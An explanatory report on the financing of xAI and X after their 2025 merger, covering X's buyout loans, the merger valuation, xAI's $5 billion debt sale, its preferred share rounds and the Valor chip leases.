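# How xAI and X were financed after their 2025 merger

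## X's buyout debt, its revenue and the terms of the merger

In March 2025 Elon Musk merged two companies he controlled: xAI, which develops the Grok AI models, and X, the social network formerly called Twitter. A new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., became the owner of both, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought that parent in February 2026. Between the two deals, the combined company had to pay for xAI's chips and the data centers it was building in Memphis, while X still owed about $12.5 billion that banks had lent for Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Capital spending by xAI and X together rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025, when they took in $3.2 billion of revenue and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Most of the money they borrowed cost between 9.5% and 13% a year, because lenders charge more when a borrower's earnings barely cover its interest, and neither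 business had earnings to spare.

### The loans of 2022

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Barclays, Mitsubishi UFJ, BNP Paribas, Mizuho and Société Générale provided the loans for the purchase. Twitter was the borrower, rather than Musk, so the company had to pay the interest.

The largest piece was a term loan, a fixed sum lent for a fixed period. Its interest rate floated at 6.50 percentage points above SOFR, the US benchmark rate for overnight secured borrowing. X had to repay 0.25% of the original sum each quarter and could repay the rest at any time without penalty. The other two pieces were bridge loans, short-term borrowing that a company means to replace with longer-term debt or the proceeds of a share sale. To encourage X to replace them, the contracts raised the margin over SOFR by half a percentage point every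 three months, up to a ceiling.

| Loan | Amount in 2022 | Interest rate | Claim on X's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term loan, due 2029 | $6,705 million | SOFR + 6.50% | First |
| First-lien bridge loan | $3,000 million | SOFR + 6.75%, rising to at most 9.50% | First |
| Second-lien bridge loan | $3,000 million | SOFR + 10.00%, rising to at most 13.00% | Second |
| Revolving credit line | up to $500 million | SOFR + 4.50% | First |

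A lien is a lender's legal claim on a borrower's assets. Had X failed, the first-lien lenders would have collected from those assets before the second-lien lenders received anything, which is why the second-lien loan paid so much more interest. The term loan was originally larger than the $6.5 billion given in Reuters reports in Cyprus Mail (2025) and ThePrint. The riskiest loan, a $3 billion one that the same reports described as unsecured, did have collateral, but its lenders were second in line. X drew $12.7 billion across the three loans, and the $13 billion that newspapers usually quote also counts the credit line.

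The two bridge loans cost X $675 million a year at their maximum interest rates. X's total annual interest exceeded $1.3 billion by the end of 2024, according to *New financials from Musk's X debt sale show changing company* (Arroyo, 2025).

### Two years on the banks' books

Banks that finance a buyout normally sell the loans to investment funds within weeks. Musk's banks had promised him the money in April 2022, and by October they were already struggling to sell other buyout debt that they had agreed to when market conditions were better (Fortune, 2022). The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates, and its policy rate stood above 3% when the purchase closed, so SOFR plus the agreed margin already exceeded both interest-rate ceilings on the bridge loans. A fund that wanted a return above 9.5% or 13% could get it only by paying less than face value for the loan, and the bank would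 bear the difference.

Selling the buyout debt at the prices bid in late 2022 would have cost the banks as much as 20% of its face value, according to Silicon UK's *Banks Look To Sell Twitter Takeover Debt*. X's business then got worse. Investors thought that Musk had overpaid and that his changes to content moderation would drive advertisers away, and at one point the market valued the debt at 60 cents on the dollar, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley, Banks Shed Bulk of X Debt With $4.7 Billion Deal* (2025). The banks refused to sell at such prices and could afford to wait because X kept paying interest, which Bloomberg estimated at about $3 billion by January 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2025).

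### The sales of early 2025

The banks sold nearly all of X's buyout debt in four sales between January and April 2025. They sold the old term loan first, about $1 billion of it in January at 90 to 95 cents on the dollar and $5.5 billion soon afterwards at 97 cents. Together these amounts roughly match the $6,571 million that X still owed on the loan. X now owed the money to new lenders on the same terms.

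X paid off its bridge loans with a new term loan at a fixed 9.50%, due in October 2029. In February the banks planned to sell about $2.97 billion of this loan, enough to repay the first-lien bridge loan. Demand was so strong that they sold $4.741 billion at full face value, and X put the extra $1.775 billion toward the second-lien bridge loan. In April X enlarged the term loan by $1.225 billion, which the banks sold at 98 cents on the dollar, and repaid the rest of the second-lien bridge loan.

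X saved nothing on the first-lien bridge, which already cost 9.50%. On the second-lien bridge its rate fell by 3.5 points, which saved about $105 million a year. (Arroyo gives the old rate as 14% and the yearly saving from the April sale as $43 million, but that saving fits a rate of 13%.) In exchange, X accepted a prepayment premium, a charge on top of face value for repaying the new loan early. The premium was 7.13% before October 2026 and lower in the two years after that. It became expensive when SpaceX repaid the loan in 2026.

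The funds that had bought first-lien debt earlier in the year had reason to dislike the April deal, because it turned second-lien debt into first-lien debt and so left more lenders sharing the first claim on X's assets. In *X Corp lender pushback against 1L doc amendment fizzles*, Padbidri and Frumes name Fidelity, Apollo and Davidson Kempner among the lenders. X offered no fee for their consent, though borrowers almost always pay one for a change of this kind. Some lenders tried to organize but gave up, and at least one decided a fight with a Musk company was not worth the trouble.

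The banks' discounts on the four debt sales totaled less than $300 million, about a tenth of the interest they had collected while holding the debt.

### What the loan buyers heard

Since 2022, Musk had become close to President Trump, and investors expected that to help his businesses. Morgan Stanley also now had better numbers to show them and could offer X's stake in xAI as security.

Lenders judge whether a borrower can pay its interest mainly by its adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, with further items removed at the company's choice. In January Morgan Stanley showed buyers adjusted EBITDA of roughly $1.2 billion for 2024, including about $400 million on revenue of $710 million in the last quarter, ThinkAdvisor reported. The heavy adjustments included adding back the cost of Musk's layoffs, and some investors were wary of revenue and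 earnings that came from "related parties" outside the social network. By April the adjusted EBITDA figure for 2024 had risen to $1.455 billion, on revenue of $2.625 billion, according to Padbidri and Frumes.

SpaceX has since published audited accounts that treat X and xAI as a single AI segment for these years. Substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X. The segment's 2024 revenue was $2,620 million, within $5 million of what X told its lenders. The accounts exclude any payments between Musk's merged companies, so the close match suggests that little of X's revenue that year came from xAI or SpaceX.

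The revenue figure was sound, but the recovery had begun more recently than the pitch implied. Revenue fell in 2024, from $2,961 million in 2023. Advertising revenue dropped by $595 million as advertisers left, and growth in subscriptions ($157 million) and data licensing ($90 million) made up less than half of that. Buyers in early 2025 saw the upturn at the end of 2024, which was helped by an election. BNN Bloomberg reported December revenue of $312 million, 40% more than a year earlier. The upturn lasted. The segment took in $727 million in the first quarter of 2025, and advertising revenue grew by $116 million over the full year, a modest gain for a company that had sold $4.5 billion of advertising in 2021.

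Earnings are harder to check, because the segment also bears the costs of xAI, which in 2024 was spending heavily and selling very little. The segment's adjusted EBITDA for 2024 was $347 million, less than a third of the January figure, but xAI's costs mean that X did not necessarily inflate its earnings by that much. Research and development expense in the segment rose from $186 million in 2023 to $1,176 million in 2024. About $700 million of the increase was for staff and computing services, which count against EBITDA; most of the rest was depreciation, which does not. Adding back the $700 million gives a crude estimate of a little over $1 billion, since some of the new spending may have been X's own and xAI had other costs besides. The 2023 accounts also support a figure of about this size, as xAI was tiny then and the segment's adjusted EBITDA was $1,222 million. So $1.2 billion for X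 alone in 2024 looks plausible, though on the high side. Accepting the April figure of $1.455 billion requires more trust in the adjustments.

Even taken at face value, the January number was thin. X's debt was about ten times its adjusted EBITDA, and $1.2 billion would not have covered an interest bill of more than $1.3 billion. Cash had dropped to about $400 million from $1.4 billion in 2022. (The April documents put it lower still, at no more than about $320 million at any time in the year to January.)

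This helps explain why Morgan Stanley talked so much about xAI. Mercer Capital (2025) reports that X received its stake in xAI in return for giving xAI access to its data. The stake was preferred stock, which is usually convertible into common shares and is paid out before them if the company is sold or wound up. X held 250 million of the 1 billion shares in xAI's first series, which was initially 25% of the company, but later share sales diluted this to about 12%. Loan buyers heard that they would have a claim on the stake, as Natarajan, Ruckin and Benitez reported, and that it was worth $6 billion, based on a funding round that valued xAI at roughly $50 billion. At the $21.65 per share that investors paid in that round, the stake was worth $5.4 billion. Either amount would cover a large part of the $12.5 billion of debt if X defaulted, but the stake didn't help X pay the interest, because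 xAI paid no dividends.

### The merger

Musk announced the merger in a post on X on March 28, 2025. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which was $45 billion less $12 billion of debt (Turner, 2025, *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation*). The deal involved no cash. X shareholders received 2.776 shares in the new parent for each share they held, and xAI shareholders received one. The buyout debt stayed with X and its subsidiaries. xAI borrowed separately that June from its own lenders, partly through senior secured notes (bonds backed by a claim on the borrower's assets that ranks ahead of the claims of unsecured creditors).

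In an all-share merger, the exchange ratio sets each side's share of the combined company, so a higher price for X gives its shareholders more and xAI's shareholders less. Two independent companies would bargain over the ratio, but Musk had voting control of both. The other shareholders were not the same on each side. Mercer Capital cites one database that listed four shareholders for X and 57 for xAI. Musk did not ask investors for approval, according to KSL's *Musk's xAI buys Musk's X social media platform for $33B*. Sullivan & Cromwell advised Musk, xAI and X together, according to its *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025). Morgan Stanley reportedly acted for both companies too, and Techdirt's *The X/xAI Shell Game* objects that the same bank had led the lending for the buyout. An ordinary buyer records what it paid for a company, but because Musk controlled both of these,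 the accounts add their old book values together and so provide no outside check on the price.

The merger valued X at $45 billion including its debt, though some earlier estimates were much lower. The fund manager Fidelity, a shareholder, had at one point cut its estimate of X's value by 79%, according to PE Insights' *Elon Musk's X secures nearly $1bn in equity at $32bn valuation*, and Data Center Dynamics put X's value at under $10 billion as late as September 2024. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the $45 billion figure was no coincidence, as it was $1 billion more than Musk had paid. The figure is about 17 times X's 2024 revenue.

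Musk's side could cite a share sale from earlier the same month as evidence for X's valuation. Fortune (2025) reported that X had sold close to $1 billion of new shares at a valuation of about $32 billion before debt, and that outside investors had taken part. The sale is better evidence than an analyst's estimate, but it is not independent. Musk was one of the buyers, and another, Darsana Capital Partners, already owned some of X's debt and so stood to benefit if X had more cash. The sale also covered only about 3% of the company.

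Part of the recovery in X's value came from the rise in xAI's. When Fidelity raised its estimate of X in late 2024, it had just marked up its xAI shares by around 70%, and Fortune (2024) reported the view that the two increases were connected. At the merger price of $80 billion, a 12% stake in xAI would be worth $9.6 billion, or nearly 30% of the value that Musk put on X's shares. Musk had set the prices of both companies, and X's depended to that extent on xAI's.

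The answer mattered less to the holders of X's debt, because they ranked ahead of every shareholder. Espen Robak of Pluris Valuation Advisors told Reuters that the debt was surely worth more after the merger. But four weeks later, buyers paid 98 cents on the dollar for the 9.50% loan that had sold at full price in February.

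## The $5 billion of loans and notes sold in June 2025

On June 2, 2025, about five weeks after selling the last of X's buyout debt, Morgan Stanley offered investors $5 billion of xAI debt in three parts: a floating-rate term loan, a fixed-rate term loan and senior secured notes. The stated purpose was general corporate spending. *Musk’s xAI selling $5 billion in debt through Morgan Stanley* (Amodeo and Wagner, 2025) noted that the money could help pay for Colossus, the Memphis data center where xAI already had 200,000 AI chips. Before the sale closed on June 30, xAI agreed to pay more interest than it first offered and to accept tighter limits on what it could do with its assets.

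### A sale with no guarantee

Morgan Stanley sold the debt on a "best efforts" basis, meaning that it would look for buyers but did not promise xAI any particular sum and would not buy any debt left unsold. The practice is not unusual, according to Reuters (2025), but it differed from the Twitter purchase, for which the banks had promised Musk the full sum in advance.

If the banks had sold X's loans to investors who wanted a higher return, the banks would have had to cover the extra cost themselves. They held the debt for over two years to avoid this. In a best-efforts sale, the bank doesn't take on the debt, so if investors find the rate too low, the borrower must raise it or borrow less.

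Bloomberg's *Musk Taps Investors for Billions Days After Washington Exit* reports that Morgan Stanley eventually profited from the Twitter financing. But xAI was a riskier borrower than X because it lost money even before paying interest.

### Orders and terms

The sale began well, with more than $3.5 billion of orders by its second day. Then Musk and President Trump fell out publicly, and Musk's government contracts came under threat. A week after the launch, orders stood at about $5 billion and Morgan Stanley was approaching smaller lenders it had passed over at the start, according to *Morgan Stanley Reportedly Widens Search For xAI Debt Buyers After Musk-Trump Rift* (Bose, 2025). Those orders were barely enough to cover the debt on sale. A bank wants far more orders than it has debt to sell, so that it can keep the rate down and do without the most demanding investors.

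By the original deadline of June 17, orders had reached about 1.5 times the debt on offer. Similar deals usually attract orders for 2.5 to 3 times the amount offered, and Reuters called the demand tepid. Three bond investors said they had turned the debt down. One pointed out that xAI had yet to make a profit and that the debt had no credit rating.

xAI had by then made two concessions that added nothing to its interest bill. It was raising $4.3 billion of new equity, which gave lenders a larger cushion because shareholders take losses first. It also changed the debt documents. The changes made it harder for xAI to move assets out of its lenders' reach and put a ceiling on its secured debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI in talks to raise $4.3 billion in equity funding* (2025). Lenders had a fresh reason to ask for a ceiling: in April, X had added to its first-lien debt without paying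 its existing lenders a fee.

The concessions did not settle the matter. Morgan Stanley extended the deadline to June 20, and xAI raised the rates on all three parts.

| Part of the debt | Offered at launch | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior secured notes, $3,000 million | About 12% | 12.5% |
| Fixed-rate loan, $1,000 million | About 12% | 12.5% |
| Floating-rate loan, $1,000 million | SOFR + 7.00%, sold at 97 cents on the dollar | SOFR + 7.25%, sold at 96 cents |

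All three parts were due on June 30, 2030. Bautzer reported the higher rates for Reuters on June 20, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the same rates. Press accounts that give 12% and 700 basis points use the launch terms.

On June 30 Morgan Stanley announced that the deal was oversubscribed. Reuters' *Musk's xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity* (2025) included both this statement and Reuters' earlier report of tepid demand. The two are compatible because a deal is oversubscribed when orders exceed the amount for sale, and orders had already reached 1.5 times that amount. Investors can also make their orders conditional on a high enough rate. Bautzer suggested that buyers had probably agreed to take the debt only at a higher yield, in which case xAI may have had plenty of orders at 12.5% and too few at 12%.

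Barclays, Mitsubishi UFJ and UBS joined the deal at the last minute. xAI had asked for them because it wanted to maintain relationships that might help it borrow again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Last-Minute Twist on xAI Deal Adds Banks Beyond Morgan Stanley* (2025).

### The interest bill

The notes and the fixed-rate loan totaled $4 billion and carried 12.5% interest, or $500 million a year. SOFR was about 4.3% in June 2025, so the floating-rate loan started at about 11.55%, or $115 million a year. Total interest was roughly $615 million a year.

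The floating-rate loan started with the lowest interest rate, but xAI received only $960 million for it, before fees, and owed $1 billion. Including that discount, a buyer who held the loan to 2030 would have earned about 12.7% a year if SOFR had stayed where it was, slightly more than on the fixed-rate debt.

Raising the rates in the last days of the sale added about $22.5 million to xAI's annual interest and cost it another $10 million up front. Most of the expense was already in the original terms. Junk-rated bonds yielded an average of 7.6% at the time, and at that rate $5 billion would have cost $380 million a year. Even X had borrowed at 9.5% in February.

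Morgan Stanley argued that combining debt with equity lowered xAI's overall cost of capital, Verdict reported. That is plausible, since people who buy shares in a loss-making startup usually hope for returns well above 12.5% a year. But the loans and notes required cash payments, which shares do not. xAI owed no interest on the fixed-rate debt until January 2026, when about $275 million was due.

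### What lenders saw of xAI's finances

Morgan Stanley showed xAI's financial figures only to investors willing to commit at least $50 million, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI expects annual earnings over US$13 billion by 2029, Bloomberg reports*. The figures were limited and unaudited, as Sherwood News' *Investors got a peek at xAI’s books and it’s losing money* noted. In the first quarter of 2025, xAI had gross revenue of $52 million and an EBITDA loss of $341 million. At that pace, annual interest on the new debt would be about three times annual revenue.

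Lenders therefore had to judge xAI mainly by its forecasts. It expected gross revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2025 and $14 billion by 2029, with EBITDA of $2.7 billion in 2027 and $13.1 billion in 2029. If xAI reached its 2027 EBITDA forecast, that would cover the interest more than four times. Until then, xAI would have to pay the interest from money it had raised from investors, including the lenders.

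The 2029 forecast is hard to believe. EBITDA of $13.1 billion on revenue of $14 billion leaves only $0.9 billion for salaries, electricity and the other costs that count against EBITDA. In the first quarter of 2025, these costs were already running at almost $1.6 billion a year. Unless the two reported figures measure different things, xAI was telling lenders it would grow revenue more than sixtyfold while cutting these costs by over 40%.

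Two weeks later, Arroyo and Shah (2025) reported a lower revenue forecast in *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt if it's burning $1B*. They wrote that investors had recently been told to expect $500 million in 2025 and more than $2 billion in 2026. The earlier $1 billion was "gross" revenue, so xAI may have been using a different measure rather than halving its forecast. On June 16, the day before the original deadline, xAI also gave selected investors more detailed figures in answer to questions raised during the sale.

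xAI was using about $1 billion in cash a month and expected to use $13 billion in 2025. It had raised $14 billion from shareholders since its founding in 2023, but only $4 billion was left on March 31, and it expected to spend nearly all of that by the end of June. It was now seeking $9.3 billion in debt and equity and planned to spend more than half of that within three months, or over $1.5 billion a month. In the longer term, it planned to invest $18 billion in data centers.

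xAI also told investors that it expected a $650 million rebate from one of its manufacturers. SpaceX's accounts, which cover all of Musk's merged companies, show only $118 million of cash from product rebates in 2025. The rest may have come later, or as a credit against new purchases.

Musk responded to the report on cash use by posting that "Bloomberg is talking nonsense". But The Wall Street Journal also reported the $13 billion projection, according to 9fin, and xAI's later results were in line with it. xAI spent $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, or nearly $900 million a month, according to internal documents that Bloomberg reviewed.

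The revenue forecast held up less well. xAI took in $208 million in those nine months, including $107 million in the third quarter, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Isn’t Alone*. To reach $500 million for the year, it would have needed almost three times its third-quarter revenue in the fourth quarter. Third-quarter revenue was also less than the roughly $150 million of interest that accrued on the new debt in that quarter.

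The reported revenue cannot have included X's. SpaceX's accounts show combined revenue of $727 million for X and xAI in the first quarter of 2025, while lenders saw $52 million for xAI. Including X's positive EBITDA would also have reduced or eliminated xAI's loss. Press reports on the sale do not list X's $12.5 billion of debt among the figures either. Lenders appear to have assessed xAI as if the merger had not happened, except that they heard xAI could train its models on X's archives for free.

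### Separate lenders under one parent

This way of presenting xAI matched the legal structure. The borrower on the two loans was X.AI LLC, a subsidiary of X.AI Corp., according to Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the arranging banks. X.AI Corp. guaranteed the loans, promising to pay if X.AI LLC could not. So did five of X.AI Corp.'s subsidiaries, including CTC Property, which has a data-center campus, and MZX Tech, which arranged to rent power equipment for the campus. X's holding company guaranteed X's own loans, which also had a first claim on almost everything that X and its subsidiaries owned. X and X.AI Corp. were sister companies under X.AI Holdings Corp., and neither had promised to pay the other's debts.

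If xAI had failed, its lenders could have claimed its chips, data centers and software ahead of unsecured creditors, but not X's advertising revenue. X would still have owed its own lenders the same amount and had the same business to repay them from.

X's lenders would still have lost some protection, because Morgan Stanley had sold them their loans partly on the strength of X's stake in xAI. The merger may have turned that stake into shares in the parent, but it was equity either way, and the June sale put $5 billion of new debt ahead of it. This hardly mattered as long as xAI did well, since the borrowed money bought equipment that could make the company more valuable. If xAI had failed, its lenders would have been paid first and the stake could easily have been worth nothing.

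If X had failed instead, xAI would have owed nothing toward the $12.5 billion, and X's lenders could not have seized the Memphis data centers. But xAI depended on X for training data. Arroyo and Shah reported that it also had access to a stockpile of advanced chips that X had bought. If X still owned those chips, they were part of its lenders' collateral, and xAI could have lost the use of them.

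It is hard to say how much either group would have recovered. SpaceX's accounts list the assets behind X's loans at $42.1 billion at the end of 2025. That figure is based on past costs and is close to the $44 billion Musk paid for Twitter, so it is a poor guide to what a failing social network would fetch. The accounts give no figure for xAI's collateral. However, SpaceX assumes in them that servers last five to six years, and xAI had to repay the notes in a single sum after five. Much of the equipment xAI owned in June 2025 would therefore have been nearly worn out by then.

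SpaceX's accounts leave some doubt about how separate the two groups were. SpaceX names X.AI Corp. as a guarantor of the loans but "xAI" as a guarantor of the notes, and elsewhere it defines xAI as the parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. Read literally, this would give the noteholders a claim on the parent, and so on its shares in X. SpaceX probably just worded this loosely, because xAI sold the loans and notes in one package and the same five subsidiaries guaranteed both. Even if the noteholders had this claim, it would not have been worth much if X was in trouble too, because X's own lenders would have been repaid first.

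The contracts did not stop Musk from rescuing either business with new money from shareholders, and some of X's lenders were counting on him to do so. One person told Padbidri and Frumes that Musk, as the world's richest man, would not give up a company he considered vital. But no contract required him to help, and Bloomberg reported that the equity xAI was raising that June would go to the AI business. The new limits on moving xAI's assets also made it harder to use them to support X. Neither business defaulted, and in March 2026 Morgan Stanley was telling both groups of lenders that they would be repaid in full, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026).

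## The share sales and chip leases of 2025 and early 2026

The June debt was the smaller part of what the combined company raised after the merger. By the end of January 2026, it had also sold about $26 billion of preferred stock in two rounds, Series D and Series E, and an outside fund had begun buying Nvidia chips to rent to xAI. The chip fund and Series E are easy to confuse because newspapers reported a figure of $20 billion for both, for the fund in October 2025 and for Series E in January 2026.

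### Series D

When the June debt sale closed, Morgan Stanley also announced $5 billion of new equity. According to SpaceX's accounts, the round eventually reached $6.4 billion, with the combined company issuing 175.0 million Series D shares at $36.56 each. SpaceX held 54.9 million of them, which cost $2.0 billion. That matches a Wall Street Journal report, carried in Al Arabiya's *SpaceX to invest $2 billion in Musk’s xAI startup, WSJ reports* (2025), that SpaceX had committed $2 billion to a $5 billion round. If the report is right, other investors had promised about $3 billion by July and added $1.4 billion later.

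The Journal put the combined company's value at $113 billion, the sum of the $80 billion and $33 billion that Musk had used in the merger. The share price is consistent with that figure. The number of shares that SpaceX exchanged or bought out in February 2026 implies that about 2.9 billion existed once Series D was complete, worth $107 billion at $36.56 each. Startup valuations usually also count options and stock awards that staff have not yet turned into shares, and another 160 million of those would bring the total to $113 billion.

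Outsiders put in $4.4 billion at roughly the merger price, which is much better support for Musk's total valuation of the two companies than X's $1 billion share sale in March. Buyers of the parent's shares were buying xAI and X together and would have paid the same price if X had been worth $10 billion and xAI $103 billion, so the sale does not show that he divided the total fairly. Existing holders also sold $300 million of shares at the $113 billion valuation, according to Sacra.

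### From $113 billion to $230 billion

Less than two weeks after the June financing closed, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (2025) reported talks to raise another $10 billion. Musk replied, "We have plenty of capital." In September Bloomberg's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) named Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Al Waleed bin Talal's Kingdom Holding as investors in the new round. Musk called a similar CNBC report "Fake news", according to The Financial Express' *Musk says xAI is not raising capital after CNBC report* (2025). In November CNBC reported that the next round would value xAI at $230 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026).

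The accounts partly support both sides. The combined company issued no preferred stock priced between Series D's $36.56 and Series E's $75.46 a share. At the Series E price, the existing 2.9 billion shares were worth about $221 billion before any new money came in, so nobody bought Series E at a $200 billion valuation. Adding options and awards brings the figure close to CNBC's $230 billion.

By December 31 the company had sold $13.5 billion of Series E shares to buyers including Valor and the Qatar Investment Authority. Bloomberg's sources had probably described the round at an early stage, before the price rose. Musk's denials could have been true only when he posted them.

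### Series E

On January 6, 2026, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. It did not say how much was debt and how much was equity, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. SpaceX's accounts show that it was all equity. The combined company had issued 179.2 million Series E shares by the end of 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it issued another 78 million preferred shares for $5.9 billion, at the same price. In total, it issued about 257 million shares for $19.4 billion. The company had authorized 265.0 million shares, worth $20.0 billion, so the announced figure was the planned size of the round, slightly more than the company raised.

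In January 2026, Tesla agreed to buy another $2 billion of Series E shares, but SpaceX bought xAI before regulators cleared the purchase. Tesla received SpaceX shares instead.

The other named investors were Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Baron Capital, with Nvidia and Cisco as strategic investors. xAI gave no individual amounts. Sacra reports that Humain, a Saudi AI company, put in $3 billion. Nvidia invested in both this round and the chip fund, but how much it put into each is unclear. Bloomberg's January story on the round said Nvidia had planned to invest up to $2 billion, while the October report of that plan placed the money in the chip fund.

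In June, Morgan Stanley had shown lenders xAI's finances without X's. The January announcement combined the two businesses, claiming "approximately 600 million monthly active users" across the X and Grok apps. It gave no separate count of Grok users and no revenue. The two businesses took in $3.2 billion in 2025, most of it from X, so a $230 billion valuation was about 72 times revenue. In the merger, Musk had valued X, including its debt, at 17 times revenue.

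X's advertising revenue also fell as the round closed, from $443 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $343 million in the first quarter of 2026.

### What preferred shareholders were promised

Buyers of both series received the same rights:

- **Dividends.** Holders ranked ahead of common shareholders for a dividend of about 5% of the issue price each year, but only if the board declared one. Missed dividends did not accumulate, and the board never declared any.
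- **Sale or winding up.** Holders could take back the issue price before common shareholders received anything, or take what their shares would fetch as common stock, whichever was more.
- **Conversion.** Holders could swap their preferred stock for common stock at any time, one share for one, with a better ratio if the company later issued certain kinds of dilutive shares.
- **Votes.** Each share had one vote. Series A, the oldest preferred stock, had ten.

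The right to the issue price protected investors against a very large fall in value. By February 2026 the claims of all preferred shareholders, including SpaceX and X, totaled about $40 billion, less than a fifth of the Series E valuation. A sale that left that much after debts could have returned every preferred investor's money.

### How the chip leases worked

Valor Equity Partners, Antonio Gracias's investment firm, organized the leases. Valor owned shares in xAI, and Gracias sat on SpaceX's board. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Valor was seeking up to $12 billion of debt to buy chips (Outlook Business, *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*). By October the plan was a $20 billion vehicle with about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, according to a Bloomberg report in China Daily (*Nvidia to finance Musk’s xAI chips as part of $20b deal*, 2025).

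Valor started with about a quarter of that. The asset manager Apollo (2026) described the deal the day after the Series E announcement. A Valor fund raised money from investors, with Nvidia as its "anchor" (a large backer whose commitment helps attract others). Apollo's funds led $3.5 billion of debt financing. The Valor fund used this and about $1.9 billion of equity to buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, for xAI's second Memphis data center.

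The fund then rented the equipment to CTC Property, the xAI subsidiary with the data-center campus. The lease was "triple net", meaning the tenant pays for insurance, maintenance and taxes as well as rent. The rent covers the fund's debt payments, and the fund's investors receive the remainder in quarterly distributions. The investors also own the chips when the lease ends, although xAI reportedly has an option to buy them, according to International Business Times' *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*.

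Valor and xAI repeated the arrangement twice in 2026.

| Lease | Equipment bought | Debt led by Apollo | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion at about 10% | $6,986 million |
| February 2026 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion at 7.375% | $6,633 million |
| April 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $6,587 million |

The equipment in the first two leases cost $10.8 billion. If the April lease covered about as much equipment as each of those, the total was about $16 billion, short of the October plan. The rent on all three leases adds up to $20.2 billion, but that includes the cost of the financing. International Business Times reported that Valor was struggling to raise the equity in October, which may be why it bought the chips in installments.

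X.AI Corp., xAI's main operating company, guaranteed some of CTC Property's obligations under the November lease, so Valor could pursue X.AI Corp. for them if the subsidiary stopped paying. Bloomberg's October description of the financing as "backed by the GPUs as opposed to the company" was therefore only partly true. After the acquisition, SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guaranteed all three leases.

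SpaceX's backing was valuable. Private Equity Wire's *Apollo makes $250m in unrealised gains from xAI* reports that Apollo bought the November debt at around 99 cents on the dollar, and that the debt traded as high as 106 cents after SpaceX acquired xAI. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* says the guarantee supported an investment-grade rating for the February debt. xAI's total rent on the same value of equipment fell by $353 million.

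### Why the leases count as debt

Bloomberg's October 2025 headline, *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt*, suggested that the borrowing would stay out of xAI's accounts. Quartz's *Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion* likewise reported that the vehicle, "not xAI, retains the debt."

The Valor fund owes the money that Apollo lent, and xAI owes the fund rent, which SpaceX's accounts also treat as debt. They classify the November deal as a "failed sale-leaseback", meaning that xAI kept so much of the use of the chips that the sale counts as a loan. The planned five-year rental covers most of the servers' expected life. The chips therefore appear among the company's assets, with $4,507 million owed to Valor at the end of 2025.

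That is almost $900 million less than the equipment cost, because xAI paid quickly. It made $885 million of lease payments in 2025, and the accounts show $66 million of interest on the lease. Adding the other $819 million back to the debt gives a starting balance of about $5.3 billion, close to the purchase price. By the end of March 2026, after the February lease, the debt to Valor was $9.0 billion.

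### Investors with more than one interest

SpaceX's $2 billion investment came partly at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders other than Musk, who had bought into a rocket company and now owned part of a loss-making AI business that Musk also controlled. The best defense of the investment is that SpaceX paid the same price as outsiders, who bought more than two-thirds of Series D. At the Series E price, SpaceX's stake was worth $4.1 billion, about twice what it had paid, although it never sold the stake.

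Tesla is a public company, and Musk owned only about 20% of it. He said in July 2025 that a Tesla investment would be "subject to board and shareholder approval", according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *SpaceX to invest $2 billion in Musk's xAI startup, WSJ reports*. Tesla also paid the Series E price, but it had a reason to want xAI well funded even if the shares were expensive, because xAI bought $506 million of Megapack batteries from Tesla in 2025.

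Nvidia's position was similar, since the fund it invested in spent the money on Nvidia's chips. Investments like this can make demand look stronger than it is, and if xAI failed, Nvidia could lose both its investment and a customer. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in September 2025 that a priority for its cash was helping other companies use AI sooner, Bloomberg reported. Even if Nvidia put the full $2 billion into the fund, that was less than a fifth of the cost of the equipment in the first two leases, and most of the money came from investors that didn't sell chips.

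The Valor leases raise the harder question of a conflict of interest, because Gracias's firm collects the rent and he is a director of the company that guarantees it. This was less of a problem in November 2025, when SpaceX did not yet own xAI, than in April 2026, when it did. If CTC Property pays in equal monthly amounts, the February lease costs roughly 9% a year, and the April lease has almost the same total rent. By April SpaceX was borrowing from banks at under 5%. But that bank loan was due within two years, while the April lease runs for five, and SpaceX may have wanted to spread its payments. Apollo's involvement is some reassurance about the interest rate on the debt, but not about the return that Valor's own investors earn.

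crypto.news' *SpaceX related party maze puts Valor and Musk in creditors spotlight* objects that xAI, Valor's funds and SpaceX's guarantees all depend on the same risk. This is a fair description of the position since February 2026. If xAI's business fails, SpaceX still has to pay the rent.

### What the money paid for

In SpaceX's accounts, the AI segment's capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025 exceeds the $8.0 billion for the rocket and satellite businesses together.

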